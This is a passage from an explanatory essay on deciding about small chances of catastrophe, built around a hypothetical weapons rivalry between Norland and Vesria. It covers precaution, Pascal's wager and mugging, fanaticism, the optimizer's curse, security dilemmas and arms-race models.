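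When the sums are large enough to make a whole country poorer, even comparing one programme's benefit with its cost no longer works. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine a society facing two disasters, each of which will halve its future consumption unless the society pays to avert it. While the society faces both, averting either one is worth 40 per cent of its present and future consumption. Averting both is worth 60 per cent rather than 80, because people who have already given up a large part of their income feel any further sacrifice more.

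If averting each disaster costs 35 per cent of consumption, both projects pass the ordinary test, because the benefit of 40 per cent exceeds the cost. But the society does best by paying for only one. Once it has paid for the first, averting the second is worth about 33 per cent of the remaining consumption and still costs 35 per cent.

It can also be a mistake to deal with the worst threat first and then consider the rest. Martin and Pindyck give an example of three disasters in which averting the first offers by far the largest benefit for its cost, yet the best plan is to avert only the second and third. They also find, in the advisers' favour, that the presence of other dangers makes each one more worth averting. Averting the first disaster is worth 40 per cent of consumption, but would be worth 33 per cent if the second did not exist.

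This applies when a minister's advisers want to spend a large share of national income on one threat and have not mentioned the others. For a $25 billion programme in a rich country, the simple test works well enough.

### Paying to decide later

Besides spending now or never spending, a government can often pay a little to keep a larger effort possible. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators buy an "option" to prevent a harm later when the harm would be irreversible and they do not know how large or likely it is. An investor similarly pays for the right, but not the obligation, to buy shares at a fixed price.

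Suppose Norland's full programme costs $40 billion and removes 5 per cent of the danger. That reduction is worth $25 billion, so starting now would lose $15 billion. Suppose also that the 1 per cent chance comes entirely from doubt about whether the weapon can work. If it can, Vesria will get it and use it unless Norland acts. A $1 billion research project would settle the question in two years.

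There is a 99 per cent chance that the researchers find the weapon cannot work, in which case Norland has lost $1 billion. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, they find that it can work. The $50 trillion loss is then certain, and removing 5 per cent of it is worth $2.5 trillion, far more than the full programme's $40 billion cost. Averaged over both results, the research brings a net gain of $23.6 billion, although the full programme was a bad investment without the research.

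Two years is a long time in a race, but with these numbers researching first is worthwhile unless the delay makes the programme almost useless. If the delay halves what the programme can achieve, the gain falls to about $11 billion, compared with a loss of $15 billion from starting at once. The research stays worthwhile as long as the late programme can remove about 0.3 per cent of the danger. Real research seldom gives such a clear answer, however, and waiting for it has no value to a government that will build the weapon whatever the researchers find, as the Manhattan Project's leaders did after Strasbourg.

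Norland can use intelligence, like the research project, to learn when to begin. Reserve capacity, such as trained specialists, spare factories and stocks of scarce materials, shortens the time needed to build the weapon after a warning. The two are worth more together, because an early warning is little use to a state that needs ten years to react. In principle, McNamara could have tried something similar in 1961 by keeping missile production lines ready and watching for new Soviet launch sites. It is hard to say whether the satellites of the time would have given enough warning.

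Irreversibility is often an argument for acting early, but Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, separates two meanings of the word. One concerns the value of staying flexible while the future is uncertain, and the other concerns unique losses that no payment could compensate for. Norland's advisers mean the second when they talk about losing their country's independence. The first can be a reason not to invest early, because Norland cannot recover the $40 billion, and if its scientists show that the weapon works, they cannot take that knowledge back from Vesria.

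### When nobody knows the odds

These calculations need at least a rough p. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't, and some think uncertainty calls for a different rule. The best known is maximin, which needs no probabilities and favors the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

Maximin seems well suited to the decision Norland's advisers face. If Norland does not build the weapon, the worst outcome is subjugation. If it builds the weapon and the weapon keeps it safe, the worst outcome is wasted money. Maximin therefore favours building.

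But that works only if the programme removes the danger completely. If Vesria could still win, the worst outcome of building is subjugation after spending a fortune, which is slightly worse than subjugation without the expense. Under strict maximin, Norland should then save its money. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so even a large fall in the chance of subjugation makes no difference.

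*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* traces milder ways of favouring caution to two ideas. One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, the view that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the odds are known.

Ambiguity aversion can make a remote threat look very expensive, but it can also make a programme to remove that threat look worthless. Suppose a minister knows only that the chance of losing $50 trillion lies between one in ten thousand and 12 per cent. An ambiguity-averse minister would use 12 per cent, which makes removing the danger worth $6 trillion. To be consistent, the minister must also assume the worst about the programme. If nobody can rule out that r is zero, the minister must assume that it is, and the programme is then worth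 nothing.

In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions under which maximin is reasonable, adapting them from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, and they must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that a government need not prepare for every catastrophe somebody can imagine.

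A cheap hedge against a plausible weapon meets these conditions fairly well, because the minister gives up little by paying for it and the possible loss is intolerable. The maximum programme meets them less well. "Whatever it costs" could mean sacrificing hospitals, schools and the rest of the army, which Norland's government presumably cares about. The programme also doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum if it might fail or start a war. The requirement of realism would also have excluded the hafnium bomb, at least until another laboratory had repeated the experiment, though it doesn't specify exactly where realistic fears end and fantasies begin.

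*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the idea that a single principle lies behind sensible caution. It argues that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong. If that is right, it is more useful to ask which precautions suit this danger than to ask how precautionary Norland should be.

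### Sunstein, Cheney and the trouble with precaution

The precautionary principle has many versions, most of them from environmental policy, and they share the idea that a government should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends a version limited to the worst dangers, under which governments should guard against the worst case wherever a catastrophe could happen. Among Sunstein's reasons is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians also put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. In some cases, too, the danger is uncertain rather than risky in the technical sense, meaning that no one can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

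Only the last of these goes beyond expected value. The other two are reasons why governments might spend less than p × r × L would justify, and governments can correct for both by calculating that product properly. So Sunstein's principle gives the advisers less support than its name suggests. It justifies paying attention to a small chance of disaster, but not treating that chance as a certainty.

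Sunstein is much harder on the broad precautionary principle. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that its most serious fault is that it gives no guidance, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". *Quick Note on Sunstein and the Precautionary Principle* recounts that he later pointed out on his blog that Cheney, in stating his rule, seemed to be endorsing the same principle as the environmentalists. Al Gore, Cheney's predecessor as vice-president, could be read as applying the rule to climate change, but Cheney did not extend it that far. A one-in-a-hundred chance is equally likely whether the threat is terrorism or climate change, though Cheney might have replied that a single attack differs from a slow accumulation of changes.

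In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein imagines a universal one percent doctrine that would forbid anything with a 1 per cent chance of causing significant harm. The doctrine would probably lead to paralysis because it would forbid so much, perhaps even doing nothing. In an example from a City Journal review, a strict reading of Cheney's rule seems to require closing America's borders completely to stop a cargo ship from smuggling in a nuclear weapon, but the closure might itself kill thousands of people by making the world poorer.

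Norland is in the same position if its weapon could start a war, because the doctrine would then forbid both building the weapon and not building it. The minister can choose between them only by comparing the danger of war with the danger of subjugation, which requires estimating p, r and q after all.

Other versions avoid the paralysis by favouring one side in advance. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve their principle for risks of "ruin", the failure of a whole system, and place the burden of proof on whoever proposes to act. Ruin deserves special treatment because nobody recovers from it. A 1 per cent chance of ruin each year becomes a 63 per cent chance over a century. In Norland, the advisers are the ones proposing to act. If their weapon could itself cause ruin, this version would require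 them to show with near-certainty that it is safe before they build it, and citing Vesria would not exempt them.

The same reversal appears in arguments about AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to the danger that AI development poses to human survival, and concludes that governments would be justified in regulating AI development without conclusive evidence. A state that raced to build AI because it feared a rival's breakthrough could use much the same principle to justify nearly the opposite policy.

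The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that rules which put avoiding disaster first conflict with other conditions that a sensible choice should meet. Defenders of precaution sometimes reply that such conflicts arise only when people compare probabilities and values that cannot be compared. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to the cases these defenders hoped to exempt, where nobody knows the odds and the outcomes share no common scale.

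Precaution can still be justified in a narrower form, when one option really is safer. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) sets out formal conditions for preferring an option whose consequences people understand to one that could bring surprises. One of its tests uses regret, which is how much worse an outcome is than the best outcome another choice would have brought. The test favours the safer option if the greatest regret that unforeseen events could cause under the risky option exceeds the greatest regret that caution could cause in the foreseeable cases, after weighting each by how seriously the decision-maker takes it. A listening post on Vesria's border or a small research team comes fairly close to being the safer option. Both doing nothing and starting a crash programme to build an unknown weapon before a frightened neighbour does could bring many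 surprises.

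## Is the argument a form of Pascal's wager?

When Norland's advisers insist that no sum of money compares with losing their country's independence, they come close to calling the loss infinite. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal used an infinite stake in the seventeenth century to recommend belief in God. Pascal did not try to prove that God exists, only that betting on God is the better gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets the gamble out as a table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite amounts:

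| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite gain | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If *p* is the chance that God exists, wagering for God has an expected value of

∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞

Wagering against God is worth f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. Wagering for God is worth more for every p above zero, so the choice is the same whether p is a half or one in a billion.

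People have used the same reasoning about worldly disasters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested in 1985 that nuclear Armageddon has infinitely negative value. In the 1970s a critic of genetic engineering wanted a total ban on recombinant DNA research if there was "even the smallest possibility" of its creating an unstoppable killer bacterium. A ban would also have prevented the use of bacteria to make human insulin, among many other benefits.

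### The mugger's arithmetic

A finite stake can raise the same problem as an infinite one. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Even 3↑↑↑3, which is far smaller, is a tower of powers of three more than seven trillion layers tall. The victim can think the threat absurdly unlikely and still find that multiplying the deaths by their probability favours paying, because adding a few symbols increases the number of deaths much faster than it reduces any reasonable estimate of the probability. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that calculated this way would pay, and he had no satisfactory solution.

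Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, made Pascal himself the victim and used numbers that are easier to follow. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which would buy him about one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. Multiplying the promised days by that chance gives an expected gain of 100 happy days, compared with the one day his money would buy, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

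Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a good defence, which he then gives up. He thinks there may be a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay him tenfold, but a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times as much. His mistake is to agree to a single probability for *any* promise before he hears how large it is. A minister can make the same mistake in a briefing. If Norland's minister accepts a one in a hundred chance that Vesria is working on something serious, the advisers cannot use that figure for a weapon that disables an entire army in an afternoon, because the more extreme claim needs its own, lower estimate.

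### Is one per cent small enough?

Pascal's wager and the mugging both let a large enough stake outweigh any improbability. The decisive-advantage argument differs because it involves a probability of one per cent, which is a hundred trillion times larger than the chance that Pascal gave the mugger. It is sensible to insure a house against fire even though the chance that it will burn down this year is well below one per cent. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seat belts and helmets, and contrasts odds of one in a million with odds of one in a hundred billion billion.

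People sometimes treat a 1 per cent risk as no risk. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) cites an experiment in which participants would not pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Wilkinson calls this "clearly foolish". It is the opposite of Cheney's error, which was to treat a 1 per cent chance as a certainty.

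A programme that removes 5 per cent of a 1 per cent danger has one chance in 2,000 of making the difference. Suppose the advisers also forgot that Vesria has only a one in ten chance of finishing first, and then only a one in ten chance of using its lead. Including both lowers the figure to one in 200,000. That may make the programme a bad buy, but checking this takes only ordinary arithmetic, not a theory of infinite stakes.

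The comparison with Pascal counts against the argument only if the probability is too small to distinguish from zero or the advisers treat the stake as infinite. Cheney's one percent doctrine sets a threshold far above such tiny probabilities, and he did not call the loss infinite, but above that threshold the doctrine ignores the odds, as the wager does.

### If survival is priceless

If the minister agrees that subjugation would be infinitely bad, the expected loss is infinite whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a billion. The advisers' recommendation would therefore stay the same even if the scientists discovered that they had overestimated the probability by a factor of ten million.

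Infinite stakes would make the advisers' argument immune to evidence, but they would not clearly favour building the weapon. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found the underlying problem in Pascal's version. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same infinite expected value as wagering outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. Even eating a hamburger has infinite expected value, since the person eating it might end up believing in God anyway. Norland has the same problem with losses instead of rewards. A programme that removes 5 per cent of the danger lowers the chance of an infinite loss from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent, but the expected loss is still infinite, so this calculation rates building the weapon and doing nothing as equally bad.

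George Schlesinger, a defender of the wager, proposed that when the expected values are infinite, we should choose the option with the greatest probability of success. In Norland that would mean doing whatever makes subjugation least likely, at any price, which is what the advisers wanted. But the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against every other threat to the country's survival, such as an epidemic, a civil war, an economic collapse or an invasion with ordinary weapons. Norland's money is finite, so the minister has to spend it where it most reduces the total chance of ruin. That requires estimating how likely each threat is and how much each programme would help, which treating survival as infinitely valuable was supposed to make unnecessary.

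A government that valued independence infinitely would fund schools and museums only to the extent that they helped the country survive. No government behaves like this. Norland lets in foreign ships and foreign students, accepting a tiny risk to the state from each in return for ordinary benefits. The advisers presumably approve, which would mean they value independence very highly, but not infinitely.

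### Fanaticism and the ways out of it

The harder puzzle concerns stakes that are finite but can grow without limit. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that for any sure benefit, however good, and any chance of winning a prize, however small, a large enough prize makes the gamble better. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and fanaticism also implies choosing it.

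This seems absurd, but it follows from steps that look reasonable. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, for 100 years at about 99.8 per cent. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

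Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of choice must accept one of three unattractive conclusions. A *reckless* theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, accepts all the trades. A *timid* theory refuses one of them, and so holds that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. A third kind of theory denies that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C must be better than A.

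The puzzle also applies to losses, including those Norland faces. A 99.9 per cent chance of losing ten provinces seems worse than the certain loss of one. If each step makes the loss ten times larger and only slightly less likely, Norland should eventually accept the certain loss of a province to avoid a tiny chance of an enormous loss. The advisers get support from Beckstead and Thomas, who think timidity is especially hard to defend for losses because extra years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

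But a country has a limited number of provinces to lose. If everything Norland has is worth $50 trillion, a $40 billion programme is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of losing it all by at least 0.08 percentage points. Because the stake is limited, the argument doesn't lead to the fanatical conclusion that any reduction in risk, however small, justifies the programme. The advisers can remove the limit by counting all future generations, or all of humanity, and then the minister does need an answer to the devil.

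Wilkinson argues for accepting fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. People's intuitions about small probabilities are poor, as the insurance experiment shows, so the feeling that fanaticism is absurd is weak evidence against it. Those who reject it also have to let distant events affect their choices in strange ways. For instance, if the total value of the world has an upper limit, the worth of saving a life today depends on how close the world is to that limit, and so partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. In some cases, they must also decline to rank two options the way they know they would rank them if they learned more.

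The main drawback of accepting fanaticism is having to accept that it would be right to let a billion people die for a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a good enough outcome. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless theories lead to an obsession with infinity, in which any chance of an infinite reward beats any finite reward. A society that thought like this might spend nearly all its wealth looking for a way to achieve infinite good, and continue long after it was almost sure that no such way existed.

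Bradley Monton takes the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), which recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. One of Monton's arguments is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of bets, where rare large wins can offset many small losses, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one in a quadrillion chance to come up. Wilkinson replies that countless people make such choices in moral matters, so maximising expected value can still work well for the world as a whole. Monton's argument seems to fit Norland better, since Norland will face very few decisions of this size and other countries' good luck would not make up for its own subjugation.

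Whether a rule tells us to ignore a small probability can depend on how we group the possible outcomes. Suppose the minister ignores anything below a threshold of one in 10,000. The advisers' one in a hundred is well above that, but the minister could divide it into a thousand ways in which Vesria might build and use the weapon, each with a chance of one in 100,000, and ignore them all. An opponent could combine many remote threats until they crossed the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, whose combined probability is below the threshold. Even then, just above the threshold, a tiny change in probability matters more than any change in the stakes. Cibinel (2023) argues that such repairs either bring back fanatical verdicts or produce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

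Another response is to put a limit on utility, so that beyond some point further gains or losses hardly count. This stops the mugger, since promising more days eventually adds almost nothing. For losses, though, a limit can encourage terrible risks. Suppose the worst possible score is −100, and Norland gives its own subjugation −99 and human extinction −100. The minister should then be willing to accept almost a 1 per cent chance of extinction to remove a 1 per cent chance of subjugation, because Norland has put subjugation so close to the bottom of the scale that nothing can count as much worse.

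Compromise between these views is difficult. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who is unsure which theory of value is right, maximizes expected utility, and follows any preference that all the theories share. That person's scale of value must be a weighted sum of the theories' scales, so if one theory's scale has no limit, the sum has no limit either. The economist John Harsanyi first proved the underlying theorem for a planner who combines different people's preferences, so the result also applies to a cabinet. If Norland's ministers combine their views this way, one minister who sets no limit on the stakes can outweigh all the others if the supposed danger is big enough.

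The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a more relaxed conclusion in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can put it aside when huge values make it give absurd results. This is sensible advice about Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't tell a minister when to do so. The one-in-a-hundred case is well within the range where the theory works.

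### The god who punishes believers

The best-known objection to Pascal is that his table leaves out other possible gods. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way", and later philosophers have shown that more gods are easy to invent. Michael Martin, for example, proposed a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*.

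Norland's advisers leave out a similar possibility, that the weapon meant to prevent ruin could cause it, through a war with Vesria or, in the AI version, through loss of control. If all these outcomes are infinitely bad, there is no way to rank the options. If they are equally bad but only finitely so, the question is again whether the programme removes more danger than it adds.

Defenders of the wager reply that the gods need not be equally likely. Jeff Jordan would dismiss the more outlandish ones because they have "no backing of tradition", and others favour Pascal's God as the simplest hypothesis. Yudkowsky similarly argues that infinite rewards from rival gods cancel easily because they are all the same size, but two finite dangers cancel only if they balance exactly. Any small difference in their probabilities, multiplied by a vast stake, will decide the matter.

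The advisers can therefore answer that subjugation is more likely than war, but they have to give reasons. They cannot dismiss war as speculative, because Vesria's weapon is speculative too. War arguably has more backing from tradition, since states have fought over a rival's growing strength, while none of the ten feared weapons described earlier gave a rival lasting dominance.

The larger the probabilities, the better anyone can make this comparison. When both dangers are around one in a hundred, the minister can look for evidence, such as how Vesria responded to earlier build-ups or whether it is hiring the right engineers. The evidence will be poor, but it may show which danger is greater. When both are around one in a billion, nothing Norland's spies could plausibly find would show which is greater, so the minister can only guess whether the programme helps or harms. The many-gods objection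 is therefore close to fatal when the probabilities are tiny, but at one per cent the advisers can answer it by making the comparison.

### Why the most alarming estimate is probably too high

Advisers usually look at many threats and bring the minister the worst. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when someone chooses the highest of several uncertain estimates, the true value tends to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

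Suppose that Vesria has several secret projects, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. Norland's analysts do not know this, and for each project they are equally likely to estimate 0.5 per cent or 1.5 per cent, so their estimates are right on average. If they study one project, the minister gets an unbiased figure. If they study three and report only the most alarming estimate, the minister hears 1.5 per cent unless all three estimates are low, which happens one time in eight. This raises the average reported figure to about 1.4 per cent. With ten projects, the minister hears 1.5 per cent in all but one case in 1,024. The reported figure is then almost always one and a half times the true chance, even though no analyst has exaggerated.

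More realistic errors give a similar result. In an example that *Optimizer's curse* takes from Smith and Winkler's paper, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates of their value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the excess grows to about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Picking the highest of several agencies' forecasts of the *same* threat inflates the estimate in the same way, which is one reason to be wary of a government that always listens to its most pessimistic agency.

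The remedy is to move each estimate towards what is normal for threats of that kind, and to move the least reliable estimates the furthest. In the simplest version,

corrected estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

where *w* is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences and not from error. If similar threats average 1 per cent, and error accounts for half the variation, w is 0.5 and an estimate of 3 per cent becomes 2 per cent.

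The correction can also change which threat ranks first. Suppose the 3 per cent estimate rests on a rumour, with a w of 0.2, and a 2 per cent estimate for another threat rests on good photographs, with a w of 0.9. The correction lowers the first estimate to 1.4 per cent and the second only to 1.9 per cent, so the minister should worry more about the second threat.

This method needs a believable average, and the record of past alarms does not supply a clean one. The bias is also smaller when the true values are far apart, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of their figures confirms. A threat that is much worse than the rest will usually rank first on its merits. Adjusting estimates toward the average does not always favour the minister either, because it also raises the lowest ones. The threat the analysts dismiss most firmly is probably somewhat likelier than they think.

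The curse applies to remedies too. If a dozen offices compete for the money, the one that promises to remove the most danger has probably overestimated what its programme can do. The minister should lower the estimates of both the programme's benefit and the chance of the threat.

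## What happens when both rivals reason this way?

Norland's case for building the weapon applies equally to Vesria. Vesria's minister and military advisers read the same scientific papers and are just as unwilling to live at a neighbour's mercy.

The two states are therefore in a security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Householders rarely have this problem, because a stronger lock doesn't threaten the neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy that could do this could also cut off other countries' trade and colonies. The British correctly saw that Germany's new fleet was aimed at them, but they often overlooked that German colonies and merchant ships were already vulnerable to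 the British fleet.

Jervis thinks the dilemma is much stronger when governments do not understand it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that any country that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". A government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will take a rival's objections as evidence of guilt. It will also see no drawback to arming except the expense, which is roughly how Norland's minister has been thinking.

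### Two games that look alike

Game theorists use two simple games to describe this situation. They differ in how each state ranks the four possible outcomes:

| Outcome for Norland | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side arms | Best | Second |
| Only Norland arms | Second | Best |
| Both arm | Third | Third |
| Only Vesria arms | Worst | Worst |

In a prisoner's dilemma, Norland does better by arming whether or not Vesria arms. The same is true of Vesria, so if they play only once, both arm and get their third choice when they could have had their second.

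The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit and leave the others with nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but he will give up on the stag if he doubts the others will stay. If Norland and Vesria are in a stag hunt, Norland wants to arm only if it thinks Vesria will.

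People can easily argue for arming without noticing which game they are playing. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway there, if only Russia did, and if both did. He reasoned that Britain would waste its money if both built but would be much worse off if only Russia did, so he recommended building. As Jervis points out, he never considered that neither side might build, a possibility Norland's advisers have also left out. If both governments preferred that outcome, some diplomacy might have saved them the cost of two railways.

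Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation easier, because each side can punish cheating in the next round. This helps little if the weapon is decisive, since the loser may be unable to retaliate.

### The burglar downstairs

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could drive two rational opponents into a fight that neither wanted. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on.

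Schelling's mathematics was more reassuring than the story. In one example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking for no good reason, perhaps by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back. Fear does not build up gradually between players who calculate this way. Knowing that the other side is worried too changes nothing, but if either side's chance rises above 50 per cent, both attack at once.

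Mutual fear of attack can build up between people who are nervous or who rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or dismiss a real bomber as a seagull. A government that becomes more afraid will tell its crews to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to retaliate for an attack that never happened. That puts its rival in more danger, so the rival also starts acting on weaker evidence.

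### From 2 per cent to everyone

Schelling assumed that each side knew how likely the other was to attack without good reason. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) instead assumed that neither side knew how reluctant the other was to arm. They found that even a very small chance of facing a rival determined to arm can make every state arm.

In their model, two states decide at the same moment whether to arm. Arming costs a state *c*, which includes money, conscience, domestic politics and anything else that makes its leaders reluctant. Each state knows its own c but not its rival's. Being the only one unarmed brings a loss of *d*, and arming alone brings a small gain, here 0.02:

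| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| State arms | −c | 0.02 − c |
| State does not arm | −d | 0 |

Suppose each state's cost, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A state whose cost is below 0.02 will arm even if it is sure that its rival won't. Only 2 per cent of possible states have a cost that low, so there is a 96 per cent chance that neither rival does. In those cases, both states would most prefer that neither arms.

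If a state thinks its rival will arm with a chance of *q*, arming is worth 0.02(1 − q) − c on average, and not arming is worth −dq. The state should therefore arm if

c < 0.02(1 − q) + dq

Let d be 1.1, slightly more than the highest possible cost. Every state can work out that at least 2 per cent of rivals will arm. Putting 0.02 into the formula for q gives 0.0416, so any state whose cost is below that should arm too. But every state can also work *that* out, so q is at least 4.16 per cent, and the next threshold is higher again. The table shows the share of possible states that arm after each round of this reasoning, with a second column for a smaller d:

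| Round | d = 1.1 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 29.0% | 12.0% |
| 20 | 91.5% | 15.4% |
| 21 | 100% | 15.5% |
| Eventually | 100% | 16.7% |

With d at 1.1, each percentage point added to the chance that the rival arms leads another 1.08 per cent of states to choose arming, so the process speeds up until every state does. With d at 0.9, each point adds only 0.88 of a point, and the chance levels off at about 17 per cent. The rounds are steps in reasoning and take no time, so by round 21 both states have concluded that they must arm, though neither has built anything.

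Both states in the example are rational and do the arithmetic correctly. Each uses expected value, as Norland's minister does, yet when d is 1.1 each pays an average of 0.5 for weapons that leave neither ahead.

Making the committed states rarer does not prevent the arms race if d stays at 1.1. If the gain from arming alone falls to 0.001, only one state in a thousand is sure to arm at the start, but everyone still arms after 49 rounds. At one in ten thousand, it takes 73 rounds. The difference between a 1 per cent danger and one a hundred times smaller matters a great deal to a government deciding how much protection to buy, but in this model both lead to the same arms race.

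### How much depends on the assumptions

The case where d is 0.9 falls outside Baliga and Sjöström's model. They assume that d is larger than the highest possible cost, so any state sure of facing an armed rival would arm. In their model, the outcome depends on how costs are distributed. Everyone arms if, for every cost c, the share of states with costs no higher than c, multiplied by d, is at least c. They call this the multiplier condition. It holds when costs are spread evenly, because some states are then always only slightly more reluctant than those that have already decided to arm.

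If most states are very reluctant to arm, the contagion can stop early. Suppose the share of states with costs below c is c², which puts most of them near the top of the range. If the gain from arming alone is about 0.14, 2 per cent of states still arm whatever happens. With d at 1.1, the contagion can then stop at less than 3 per cent.

Andrew Kydd's 1997 model, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it, avoids the contagion in another way. It has only two kinds of state, "greedy" states that want war and "security seekers" that want peace. Suppose that 2 per cent of states are greedy and that arming costs every security seeker 0.5. With d at 1.1 and a gain of 0.02, a security seeker should arm only if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to arm. Greedy states are much too rare to make it arm on their own. Two security seekers may still arm if each expects the other to, but they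 need not expect this.

Kydd's conclusion seems closer to how governments think, since few cabinets follow an argument through 21 steps, and after five steps fewer than 12 per cent of states in the first example have decided to arm. But Baliga and Sjöström's result needs only a short chain if the loss d is large enough, and the decisive-advantage argument is in effect a claim that d is enormous. If d is 50, the first 2 per cent push the threshold above 1 in the second round, and every state arms. The belief that makes Norland's advisers want the weapon therefore also makes an arms race much harder to avoid, if Vesria shares it.

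### What talking first can do

As a remedy, Baliga and Sjöström also suggest that the two states talk before deciding whether to arm. It isn't obvious why this should work, since no world court will punish a broken promise, and every state wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful.

Their solution has each state declare itself a "hawk" or a "dove":

- If both say "hawk", neither arms.
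- If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm.
- If both say "dove", the reluctant states hold back and the most eager ones arm.

Oddly, two states that both call themselves hawks leave each other in peace. The states most eager to arm all pretend to be doves, because this gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. Only moderately tough states call themselves hawks. They are willing to arm or stay unarmed as long as they match their rival, and by calling themselves hawks they learn exactly what the rival will do. Two self-declared hawks therefore know that neither is among the most dangerous states. The absence of these moderately tough states from the self-declared doves also breaks the chain of nearly committed states through which fear would otherwise spread.

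Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the example with d at 1.1 shows that both states always arm without talks. With talks, neither arms about half the time, both arm about a sixth of the time, and in the remaining third one state arms against a rival that trusted it. If only one state in a thousand is committed to arming, talks end with neither side arming in 82 per cent of cases, both arming in 3 per cent, and only one arming in 15 per cent. As committed states become rarer, the chance of an arms race approaches zero.

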